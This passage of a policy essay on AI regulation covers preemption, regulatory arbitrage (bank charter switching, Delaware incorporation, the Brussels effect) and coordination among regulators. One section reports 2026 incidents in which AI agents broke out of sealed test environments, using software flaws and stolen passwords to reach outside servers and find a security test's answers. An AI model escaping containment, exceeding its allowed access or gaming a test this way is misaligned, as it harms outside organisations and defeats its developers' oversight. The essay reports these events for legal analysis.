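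*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against relying on that reading. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four legal routes by which the Act might apply to internal use, and the objections to them. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use. It also covers some systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU, so an American model that wrote software for European customers might qualify. But the Act exempts systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research, and a developer could argue that its internal model falls under this exemption.

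California's SB 53 addresses part of this issue more clearly. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A second authority is useful here because a state law explicitly covers something that Europe's more elaborate law may miss. However, the state learns only what the developers' own assessments found.

### The AI agents that left their test environments

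The dispute over unreleased models became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), the models used unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a security test. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September.

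*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two days later. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but that it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted to know how the companies contain and test their models, and whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

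By early December the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) pointed out that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. The companies can argue that they planned only a laboratory test, and the Commission can reply that Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems regardless of that plan.

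The Commission takes a broad view of its authority. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an earlier escape in May, and such a report could be required only if the Act can apply to a model in testing. The lifecycle argument is strongest for a model that a company later releases, because the company then clearly becomes its provider, and weaker for a research model that the company never releases.

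Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is built around products entering the market, so using it on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers exist and that the Commission's AI Office mainly needs staff, money and political support. Both could be right, since a well-staffed office can investigate now and let a court settle the limits of its powers.

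Incident reporting raises the same difficulty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones. If they don't have to, the Commission might learn of the next escape only when the company volunteers the information or the victim complains. Regulators can't count on victims to complain, since Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly seek to hold it liable.

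American authorities also had reasons to hesitate. Prosecutors could consider the federal hacking statute, but it generally requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI had intended a contained test. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, which this one did not. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but lawyers could dispute whether that happened here. Several authorities therefore had a possible claim to the case, but each could doubt that it was responsible for it.

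The Commission pursued it anyway, which fits Buzbee's account. Because the Commission is the only supervisor of general-purpose models, critics would know to blame it if it did nothing.

### Preemption without a federal rule

Congress can create a gap by overriding state laws without passing a federal law to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have done this by barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

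Employee health insurance shows how long such a gap can last. In 1974 Congress displaced most state laws on employers' benefit plans and wrote detailed federal rules for pensions but few for health benefits. Vermont later began collecting data on medical claims to study prices and treatment, and it sought data from employers that insured their own workers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the state could not require this reporting, although no federal agency was collecting the same data. The employers may have been right that fifty different reporting systems would be a burden, but the ruling did not provide a single national system instead.

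Preemption also weakened the rules on mortgages before the financial crisis. In 2004 a federal banking regulator exempted national banks from many state laws against predatory lending, though they remained subject to some standards of its own. In *The Preemption Effect* (2010), Lei Ding and colleagues found evidence that the exempted banks' loans became riskier in states with strong laws. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, cites this and other works on the subject in its defence of state regulators. The mortgage market had many other problems at the time, so preemption can account for only part of the crisis.

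If a federal statute displaced SB 53 without replacing it, regulators of frontier AI would probably lose information first. California would stop receiving incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and no federal agency would automatically start receiving them. The auditors promised under the White House accord would still work for the companies. State fraud and personal injury laws might survive, depending on how Congress worded the statute, but people usually invoke those laws after they have been harmed.

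Removing a duplicate rule, by contrast, loses little. For example, Congress could abolish the separate state reports if New York's 72-hour report went to a federal agency that shared it with the states. To tell duplicate rules from other rules, Congress would have to check whether a federal body would perform the function of each duty in the state laws, which a general ban on state AI laws does not do.

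## Regulatory arbitrage between jurisdictions

When several bodies share authority, a company can sometimes choose which one regulates it. Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a regulator, location or legal form to face weaker rules. Unlike a family that moves to a town with lower taxes and gives up the services that higher taxes would fund, a company that moves to avoid a safety rule may give up very little, because the rule mainly protected other people.

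### When moving pays

A company gains by moving to a jurisdiction with laxer rules if the savings exceed the cost of moving plus the profit on any sales it loses. The lost profit depends mainly on whether the rules apply where a company makes its product or where it sells it.

Suppose a country requires safety tests for every large AI model trained there. Over five years, the tests and the delays they cause would cost one developer $100 million, while using data centres abroad would cost it an extra $60 million. The rule covers only training, so the developer can move its training abroad without losing any sales at home (*L* is zero). It does so and saves $40 million. People in the country still use the model, but it hasn't gone through the required safety tests.

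If the rule instead covered every large model sold in the country, wherever it was trained, moving the training would cost the developer $60 million and save nothing. The developer could escape the rule only by leaving the market, which would cost little directly but give up all its profit there. If that profit were $2 billion, leaving would cost 20 times as much as it saved.

A rule on sales is therefore harder to escape, but only if the market is profitable enough for the developer to stay. If the developer expected just $80 million of profit in the country, it would withdraw, and residents would lose the product instead of getting a safer one. The rule also doesn't cover models that a developer never sells, and it can't stop someone abroad from using a model to harm the country's residents.

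The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. The EU's AI Act instead requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and its preamble says that this applies wherever the training happened. Other developers can now see the advantage of training abroad to avoid British law, though Getty's case does not show that Stability AI did so.

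### Banks that choose their examiners

The best evidence on arbitrage comes from American banking, where a bank can change its regulator without moving its branches. A bank with a national charter, or licence, answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve (the Fed) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Simply comparing the ratings that regulators give banks would be misleading, because one regulator's ratings could be better either because it is lenient or because sounder banks chose it.

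In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used a 1994 law to separate these explanations. To spare state-chartered banks two examinations in the same year, the law led state and federal examiners to take turns, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The banks did not choose whose turn it was, so the economists could compare the ratings that two regulators gave the same bank under the same rules, on a scale from 1 (little concern) to 5 (extreme concern).

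From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of bank downgrades and state examiners made 38 per cent. The split was 73 to 27 where the Fed took turns with the states, and 60 to 40 where the FDIC did. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, which partly offset the federal downgrades. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and more capital to absorb losses, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

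Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, but banks failed more often in states whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones. Banks whose two regulators disagreed more were also more likely to fail later. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, so weak local economies could partly explain both the leniency and the failures.

Agarwal and his co-authors considered a kinder interpretation, in which quick state examinations alternate with thorough federal ones. They thought this unlikely, because state examiners upgraded banks that federal examiners had downgraded, and the gap between their ratings widened in bad times, when banks most needed a thorough examination. State regulators' lack of money and trained staff explained part of their leniency. The study found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them.

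The banks in that study did not choose their examiners, so it shows only what a bank might gain by choosing. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied banks that chose theirs by switching between national and state charters. Among national banks rated a mediocre 3, roughly two thirds of those that switched received a better rating at the next examination, compared with about a third of those that kept their charter.

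Regulators are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so the banks that switched may already have been improving. To allow for this, Rezende calculated the fees that the OCC and each state would charge a bank based only on its size. The difference in fees gave banks a reason to switch that was unrelated to their health. Switching in either direction still improved ratings, and banks that had switched failed more often than other banks with the same rating. Most of these regulators depend on fees from the banks they supervise, which gives them a reason to treat new ones generously.

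Colonial Bank changed regulators three times, in 1997, 2003 and 2008. Before the last switch, the OCC was preparing to downgrade it. Colonial failed in 2009.

Banks have other reasons to switch regulators. A Richmond Fed article reported that most charter changes since the financial crisis had been small banks moving to state regulators. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth said in the article that a small bank is more likely to get its phone call answered by a state regulator than by the OCC. Supporters of divided authority hope for this kind of local fit, but it is hard to distinguish from leniency as a motive, because a bank may want both and will admit only to wanting the local fit.

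### Countrywide and the end of its regulator

Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, planned to move $88.9 billion of assets from a national bank charter to a savings bank charter, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). That meant leaving the OCC and the Fed for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which also supervised Washington Mutual. The OTS approved the switch in March 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid* (2007).

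Countrywide told the public it wanted a single regulator that specialised in housing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found other reasons in the company's internal papers. One briefing paper described the OTS as "not as intrusive" as the Fed and as generally considered less sophisticated. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote that the Fed was "troubled by pay options while the OTS is not". Pay options were mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow, and they made up much of Countrywide's business. The OTS had also been recruiting, through what the commission called an "outreach effort".

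These papers are good evidence of Countrywide's motive, but weaker evidence that the switch did harm. Countrywide had made many of its riskiest loans while the Fed and the OCC still supervised it, and by August 2007, five months after the approval, it was struggling to borrow money.

The possibility of switching probably did more harm than this particular switch. In late 2005 federal agencies drafted guidance warning lenders about risky mortgages. The commission reported that opposition from the OTS helped delay it for almost a year. Susan Bies, then a Fed governor, recalled concern that stricter treatment of the Fed's banks would put them at a disadvantage against lenders it did not regulate. Companies that never change regulator can therefore still benefit because others might.

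Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and other federal agencies took over its work in July 2011. *The Death of a Regulator*, by João Granja and Christian Leuz, compared the OTS's former banks with others before and after the change. The new supervisors were stricter, but the former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10 per cent, although many bankers had feared that stricter supervision would reduce lending. Most of the increase came from banks with plenty of capital. Granja and Leuz concluded that strict supervisors had made banks correct poor management and lending practices. Some of these banks were also moving away from mortgages after the crisis, but Granja and Leuz found that this could not explain the whole increase.

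The Regulatory Review's *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2012) reported a comparison more favourable to the OTS. Shares in savings banks and ordinary banks performed similarly during 2008, with no statistically significant difference. The article did not present this as definitive evidence about regulator shopping. Share prices in 2008 are also a poor guide to the quality of supervision, because the panic that year lowered the share prices of well-supervised and badly supervised banks alike.

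### The dispute over Delaware

Changing a company's legal home can be even easier than changing a bank's charter. An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders wherever it does business. In the switching rule, *M* is mostly lawyers' fees and *L* is zero. About two thirds of the largest American companies have chosen Delaware, which earns a large share of its revenue from the fees companies pay to the state.

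The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that Delaware had won a "race for the bottom" by favouring managers, who choose where to incorporate, over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, so managers who need investors' money have a reason to choose good ones. The evidence has not settled the matter. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the difference had since disappeared.

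Delaware responds to the threat of companies leaving. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, and other companies considered following. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with a controlling owner. Supporters said the change made the law more predictable, while critics said Delaware had given in to its most powerful customers.

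Even if Winter was right about shareholders, his argument would do little to justify arbitrage in AI safety. Shareholders choose to invest and can offer less for shares if they distrust the rules. Someone whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack made no deal with the developer and cannot protect themselves this way.

### How strict rules spread

Competition among jurisdictions can also make rules stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emissions standards. Carmakers would not give up California's buyers, so they built cleaner cars. Once a carmaker had paid for the new technology, it had less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere, and some reason to support it, since competitors would then have to pay too.

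The effect requires a large, rich market where people want strict rules, outside producers who depend on selling there, and compliance that costs less than losing those sales. It works best if some producers expect to gain from strict rules, and far better for rules about a product than for rules about how a company makes it. California can ban the sale of cars that pollute too much, but the cars that meet its standard may still come from factories that pollute.

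The legal scholar Anu Bradford named a similar process the Brussels effect in 2012 and listed five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must cover something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a different version for each market.

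The last condition is often decisive. Suppose that applying a strict European rule worldwide would cost a company an extra $30 million, while making a separate version for Europe would cost $50 million. The company will sell the strict version everywhere. If it could make the European version for $1 million by switching off a feature, customers elsewhere would get no benefit from the rule.

Apple has responded to some EU rules by changing its products worldwide and to others by changing them only in the EU. It moved its iPhones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, which the law and technology scholars Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite as an example of the Brussels effect. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple allowed them in the EU and kept them out of the United States. Apple could limit that change to the EU because software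 can check which country a user is in, whereas making iPhones with a second type of charging port requires a second production line.

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will avoid training a separate one for Europe, so European rules about training could spread to other jurisdictions. Filters and features added after training are cheap to vary by country, so rules about them are less likely to spread. The benefits of publication rules spread most easily, because anyone in the world can read a safety framework that California requires a company to publish.

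Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU will set the standard for AI in the near future, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and economic rivalry. They expect countries to cooperate selectively and keep separate rules where it matters most to them. The EU's recent postponement of the duties for high-risk uses fits their forecast in one respect, because setting the standard requires strict rules and the delay makes the EU's rules less strict, at least for now.

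### AI products that Europe did not get

In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. This was the second European delay for Apple's AI features, and this time the company gave no date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). After the first delay, European iPhones received the features in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

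Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access, for the delay. According to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), Apple said it would have to give any company's assistant "direct access" to users' data without essential protections, and that the European Commission had rejected its plan to open up gradually over 18 months. The Commission replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI assistant would have an equal chance on iPhones. A spokesman said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only".

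Apple's plans for its other devices support its claim that the law influenced its decision. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple also promised Siri AI to EU users of Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset. The same privacy and AI laws cover those users, but the Commission has applied the relevant duties to the iPhone and iPad systems, not to the Mac's. Only the two sides' technical proposals could show whether Apple could have complied safely. The case also concerns a competition law, so it provides little evidence about how companies respond to safety rules.

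Meta has also used its licence to avoid some European legal risk while its models could still reach Europeans. In 2024 it said it would withhold from the EU its models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for its Llama 4 models in 2025 barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly, but Europeans could still use products that someone elsewhere had built on them.

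Each company withdrew a product from a strict regulator's market rather than moving to a laxer regulator. The switching rule predicts this when a product's expected profit in a market is smaller than the cost of compliance. Both companies kept selling other things in Europe, which makes *L* much smaller than if they had left altogether.

A few announcements cannot show how many products the EU has missed. Companies also delay launches because they need to translate software or lack computing capacity, and they may blame a regulator for delays that have other causes. A reliable estimate would need the launch dates of many products in several markets, including lightly regulated ones where companies also launched late.

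### Threats to leave and actual moves

Companies often warn that regulation will drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI told California's legislators that their bill on catastrophic harms could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, answered that it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. A company could not avoid such a rule by moving its offices to Texas, because it would also have to stop doing business in California.

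In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because officials there might block the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied any such plans. It remained in California and completed the restructuring the following month, after agreeing to conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with fewer rules, but names no developer that has done so. Some AI companies have moved people or computing across borders, though for reasons other than safety rules.

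Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. It cited efficiency, but it also had American investors, and the United States restricted investment in Chinese AI companies. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. A company that leaves a jurisdiction may still be subject to its authority, which adds to the drawbacks of moving.

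The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on rented servers with Nvidia chips. American export controls kept such chips out of China but did not then prevent Chinese companies from renting them in many other countries. Because the controls depended on where the chips were, the engineers could get around them by taking their data abroad.

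A company can't easily move a data centre, but it can choose where to build the next one. To power its second large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines in 2025 just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Residents and environmental groups had already challenged its turbines in Memphis, where the county eventually required a permit. Mississippi officials let temporary turbines run for up to a year without one. The Southaven site was a former power plant, so xAI also had practical reasons to choose it.

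Both states' air rules could have applied to the same kind of machine, and the smoke crosses the state line anyway. But these rules covered pollution, not AI safety. Developers usually look for cheap electricity, land, tax breaks and a fast grid connection, and a safety rule would have to be very expensive to outweigh those. If the safety rule applied to sales, building elsewhere would not avoid it.

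### Lobbying instead of moving

A company that cannot escape a rule can try to weaken it. Lobbying is profitable if the expected saving exceeds the cost. In the earlier example, a rule on sales cost the developer $100 million and moving saved nothing. If $10 million of lobbying gave it a 20 per cent chance of defeating the rule, the expected saving would be $20 million, twice the cost. Companies therefore have most reason to lobby against the rules that are hardest to escape. Lobbying can also do more damage than moving, because it can remove the rule for every company and not just the one that leaves.

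In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies that depend on customers in Europe, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August, but the EU later postponed those for high-risk uses. The technical standards that companies needed were also late, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed to the postponement.

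In the United States, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light regulation and a national standard in place of state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic may have done so because it believes AI is dangerous, but like Vogel's carmakers, it would also gain from rules that make its competitors pay for precautions it already takes.

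## Coordination without a merger

Companies can more easily play regulators off against each other when the regulators act alone. But regulators can coordinate without merging. They can buy services from one another, sit on a joint board, follow a lead authority, accept one another's approvals, or share information. A central government can also set a minimum or maximum standard and leave the rest to others. These arrangements differ mainly in who has the final say and what happens when someone doesn't cooperate.

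### Buying a service from another government

When Lakewood became a city in 1954, it bought patrols from the Los Angeles County sheriff instead of creating its own police department. Most cities that formed in the county over the next few years copied this "Lakewood Plan", and about 40 of the county's 88 cities still buy their policing from the sheriff. The city council decides how much patrol it wants, while the sheriff hires, trains and commands the deputies. A dissatisfied city can end the contract and start its own force.

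That threat weakens with time, because a city that has gone decades without a police department would need to find stations, cars and officers all at once to start one. Checking the work can also be hard, and Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren warned in 1961 about buyers who cannot measure what they buy. Compton closed its police department in 2000 and hired the sheriff. In 2022 it sued, alleging that deputies had recorded patrol time they hadn't worked.

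Contracts can also harm people who never signed them. The political scientist Gary Miller argued in *Cities by Contract* (1981) that residents formed many of the new cities to avoid paying for services that poorer people elsewhere in the county needed. The Lakewood Plan made new cities cheap to form, since they no longer had to build their own departments. Cities with their own police complained that the county undercharged the cities that bought its services and made everyone else pay the difference.

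A small AI regulator could use contracts in the same way, deciding which tests it wants and paying a better-equipped body to run them. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it test general-purpose models. The Commission still needs enough experts of its own to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

### Europe's lead authority for personal data

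The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives one national authority the lead in each cross-border case, usually the authority of the country where the company has its main European office.

On 25 May 2018, the day the law took effect, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority that Facebook was forcing users to accept advertising based on their personal data. Facebook's European headquarters was in Dublin, so the case passed to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission investigated and, in October 2021, sent a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, which had four weeks to object.

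As lead authority, Ireland drafted a decision that accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for explaining its practices badly. Ten other national authorities objected. When the lead authority rejects such objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where every national authority has a seat. The board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach two thirds in time, and its decision binds the lead authority. In December 2022 the board rejected Meta's argument, and Ireland then fined the company €210 million over Facebook. The board had also ordered Ireland to open a further investigation. Ireland challenged that order in the EU's General Court and lost in January 2025.

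The other authorities could therefore overrule an Irish draft, but they had no good way to make Ireland produce one. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that 98 per cent of major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, though the Irish authority disputed the group's figures. Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok also have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the regulator of a small country was handling complaints from across Europe. National procedures also differed, and companies with a lot of money at stake contested each step.

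Critics also suspect that Ireland is reluctant to upset an industry that provides many of its jobs and much of its tax revenue. That motive is hard to prove. Ireland has imposed some of the largest fines under the law, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, but it had not proposed a fine in that case before the board ordered it to impose one.

A procedural regulation that the EU adopted in November 2025 will apply from April 2027. It normally gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft, with up to 12 more for complicated cases. Even the full 27 months would be much shorter than the 40 months that Ireland took in the Facebook case. The lead authority must also send the others an early summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree before it has spent years on an investigation. The regulation also harmonises the rules for accepting complaints and hearing both sides. But the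 same authority still leads the case, and the regulation cannot give it more staff.

OpenAI has dealt with European data regulators both with and without a lead authority. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. OpenAI had no European headquarters then, so the Italian regulator did not have to defer to another country's regulator. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Dublin office responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's regulator became the lead authority. This spares OpenAI separate proceedings in many countries, but a slow lead regulator can hold up a case that a faster one would have finished.

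### Joint boards and joint rules

Unlike most joint boards, which can only advise their members, the European Data Protection Board can overrule them. OECD researchers found a smaller productivity gap in divided regions that had a metropolitan body, which suggests that a body without binding powers may still be useful.

Each EU member state has a representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and national authorities on applying the AI Act. The board has met regularly since September 2024. In August 2025, the board and the Commission approved a code of practice as an adequate way for companies to show that their general-purpose models comply with the Act. But a national authority can ignore the board's advice on most other subjects, so the board cannot guarantee that every country will interpret the Act the same way.

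British regulators have a looser arrangement. The competition, data protection and communications regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. The forum has published joint research on how to audit algorithms. In 2024 it opened a trial advice service that gave companies one answer to questions involving more than one regulator. The advice was informal and did not bind any of the four regulators. No one in the forum can settle a disagreement between members. A House of Lords committee had recommended in 2021 that the forum be established in law, but the government preferred to keep it voluntary.

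Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU launched an international network in November 2024. They have since run joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. In the first exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Without this finding, two institutes might mistake a difference in method for a difference in danger. The network cannot demand a model from a company or order any member to act on a result. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from its name, and it now presents itself as a network for measurement, evaluation and science.

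*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, argues that the US Congress often has good reasons to give several agencies related tasks, and that coordination can reduce the drawbacks while keeping the benefits. It describes four main tools for coordination: consultation, written agreements between agencies, joint policymaking, and direction by the president.

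Written agreements between agencies are common but weak, because courts rarely enforce them and agencies often don't track compliance. Consultation can be almost as weak if an agency can ignore the advice it receives. Freeman and Rossi preferred duties that leave a public record, such as explaining in writing why an agency rejected another's advice.

Joint rules are the closest form of coordination between separate agencies. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued matching standards for the greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy of new cars. California agreed to treat cars that met the federal standards as meeting its own, so carmakers could satisfy all three regulators with one range of cars. The White House helped negotiate the deal, and a later administration undid much of it.

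When agencies have to agree, the slowest or most stubborn one determines how long it takes. Five American financial regulators jointly wrote the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, and finished in December 2013, about two years late. Several generations of AI models could be released during a similar delay. The president can direct agencies to act faster, but only federal ones, and can also lead them all to make the same mistake.

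### Accepting one another's work

Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts the others' approvals. Germany once barred a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained too little alcohol for German rules. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that a member state must generally admit goods that another member state lawfully allows, unless it has a strong reason to refuse. One state's decision can then apply in the others without a common rule for liqueur.

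The danger of accepting approvals made elsewhere is that a careless one also counts everywhere. European law let a maker of breast implants sell them throughout the EU once a single authorised body had certified its quality controls. A German body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company PIP, which was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP's implants.

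In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) recommend "regulatory interoperability" for AI, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between different authorities' rules. They hope it will help trade and stop companies from shopping for the easiest regulator. Recognition has these effects only if the rules or the quality of inspection are already similar, and otherwise it rewards companies that shop around.

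A more cautious arrangement is for regulators to share an inspection but make their own decisions. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer can have one audit of its quality controls, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the report. Each regulator can still reject the product. AI regulators could share a test of a frontier model in the same way, although anything the tester missed would be missing from everyone's evidence.

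California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, already lets the state's emergency services office accept a federal incident reporting system in place of its own if the federal standards are at least as strict. Once a suitable federal system exists, California could therefore end duplicate reporting without Congress overriding its law.

The lightest form of coordination requires authorities to share information but leaves each to make its own decisions. Even this can fail, as it did when Washington Mutual's main regulator resisted giving the backup regulator more access. Secrecy laws can also block sharing. The US government's test of AI models' hacking abilities is classified, so a state official without a security clearance could not see the results for a model the state regulates.

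### One audit under a ceiling and a floor

A central government can decide part of a question itself by setting a floor or a ceiling. Illinois's yearly audit of the largest AI developers is a good example.

Suppose Congress requires an audit every two years and each audit costs $2 million (both figures are invented). A developer sells the same model in every state. If the federal rule is a ceiling, Illinois can't enforce its own rule requiring yearly audits, so the developer pays $10 million for five audits over ten years. A flaw that appears just after one audit could go unexamined for almost two years.

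A federal floor leaves the Illinois rule in place. The company has one audit a year and pays $20 million if Illinois accepts the federal audits in the years when both are due. If Illinois requires its own auditor every time, the company needs 15 audits and pays $30 million. The cost of a floor therefore depends partly on whether the authorities accept each other's audits.

Texans use the same model, so they benefit from the extra audits too. They may also pay for them through higher prices, although they never voted for the legislators who wrote the rule. For products like this, a federal floor lets the strictest state set the standard for the whole country. This is a reasonable objection to floors, and it is stronger for frontier models than for rules about how a local employer uses software. But a federal ceiling prevents states from making up for a weak federal rule, which Congress may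 take years to strengthen.

### The bills before Congress

President Trump's December 2025 order asked for a bill to override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models.

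By that test, the draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, along with the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the frontier laws would be "federalized". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the existing state floor into "a federal ceiling". The legal research group LawAI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but advised against passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

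In July the two representatives introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create "a uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. States would keep authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases. This change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *ICYMI* from Trahan's office.

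The July preemption was narrower, but it had no end date, which ARI complained about. The bill also lacked a clause tying preemption to the new federal duties, so the ban on state rules could have survived even if a court struck those duties down.

States would have kept a share of enforcement. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Having up to 51 enforcers would be a good backup if federal officials neglected a case, but it would not help if the federal rule were too weak.

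Pressure for a floor grew after AI agents escaped from their test environments that summer. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for "a strong floor" that would leave states free to add rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft that month would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described senators as divided over how far such a bill should go.

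Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and it would preempt some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

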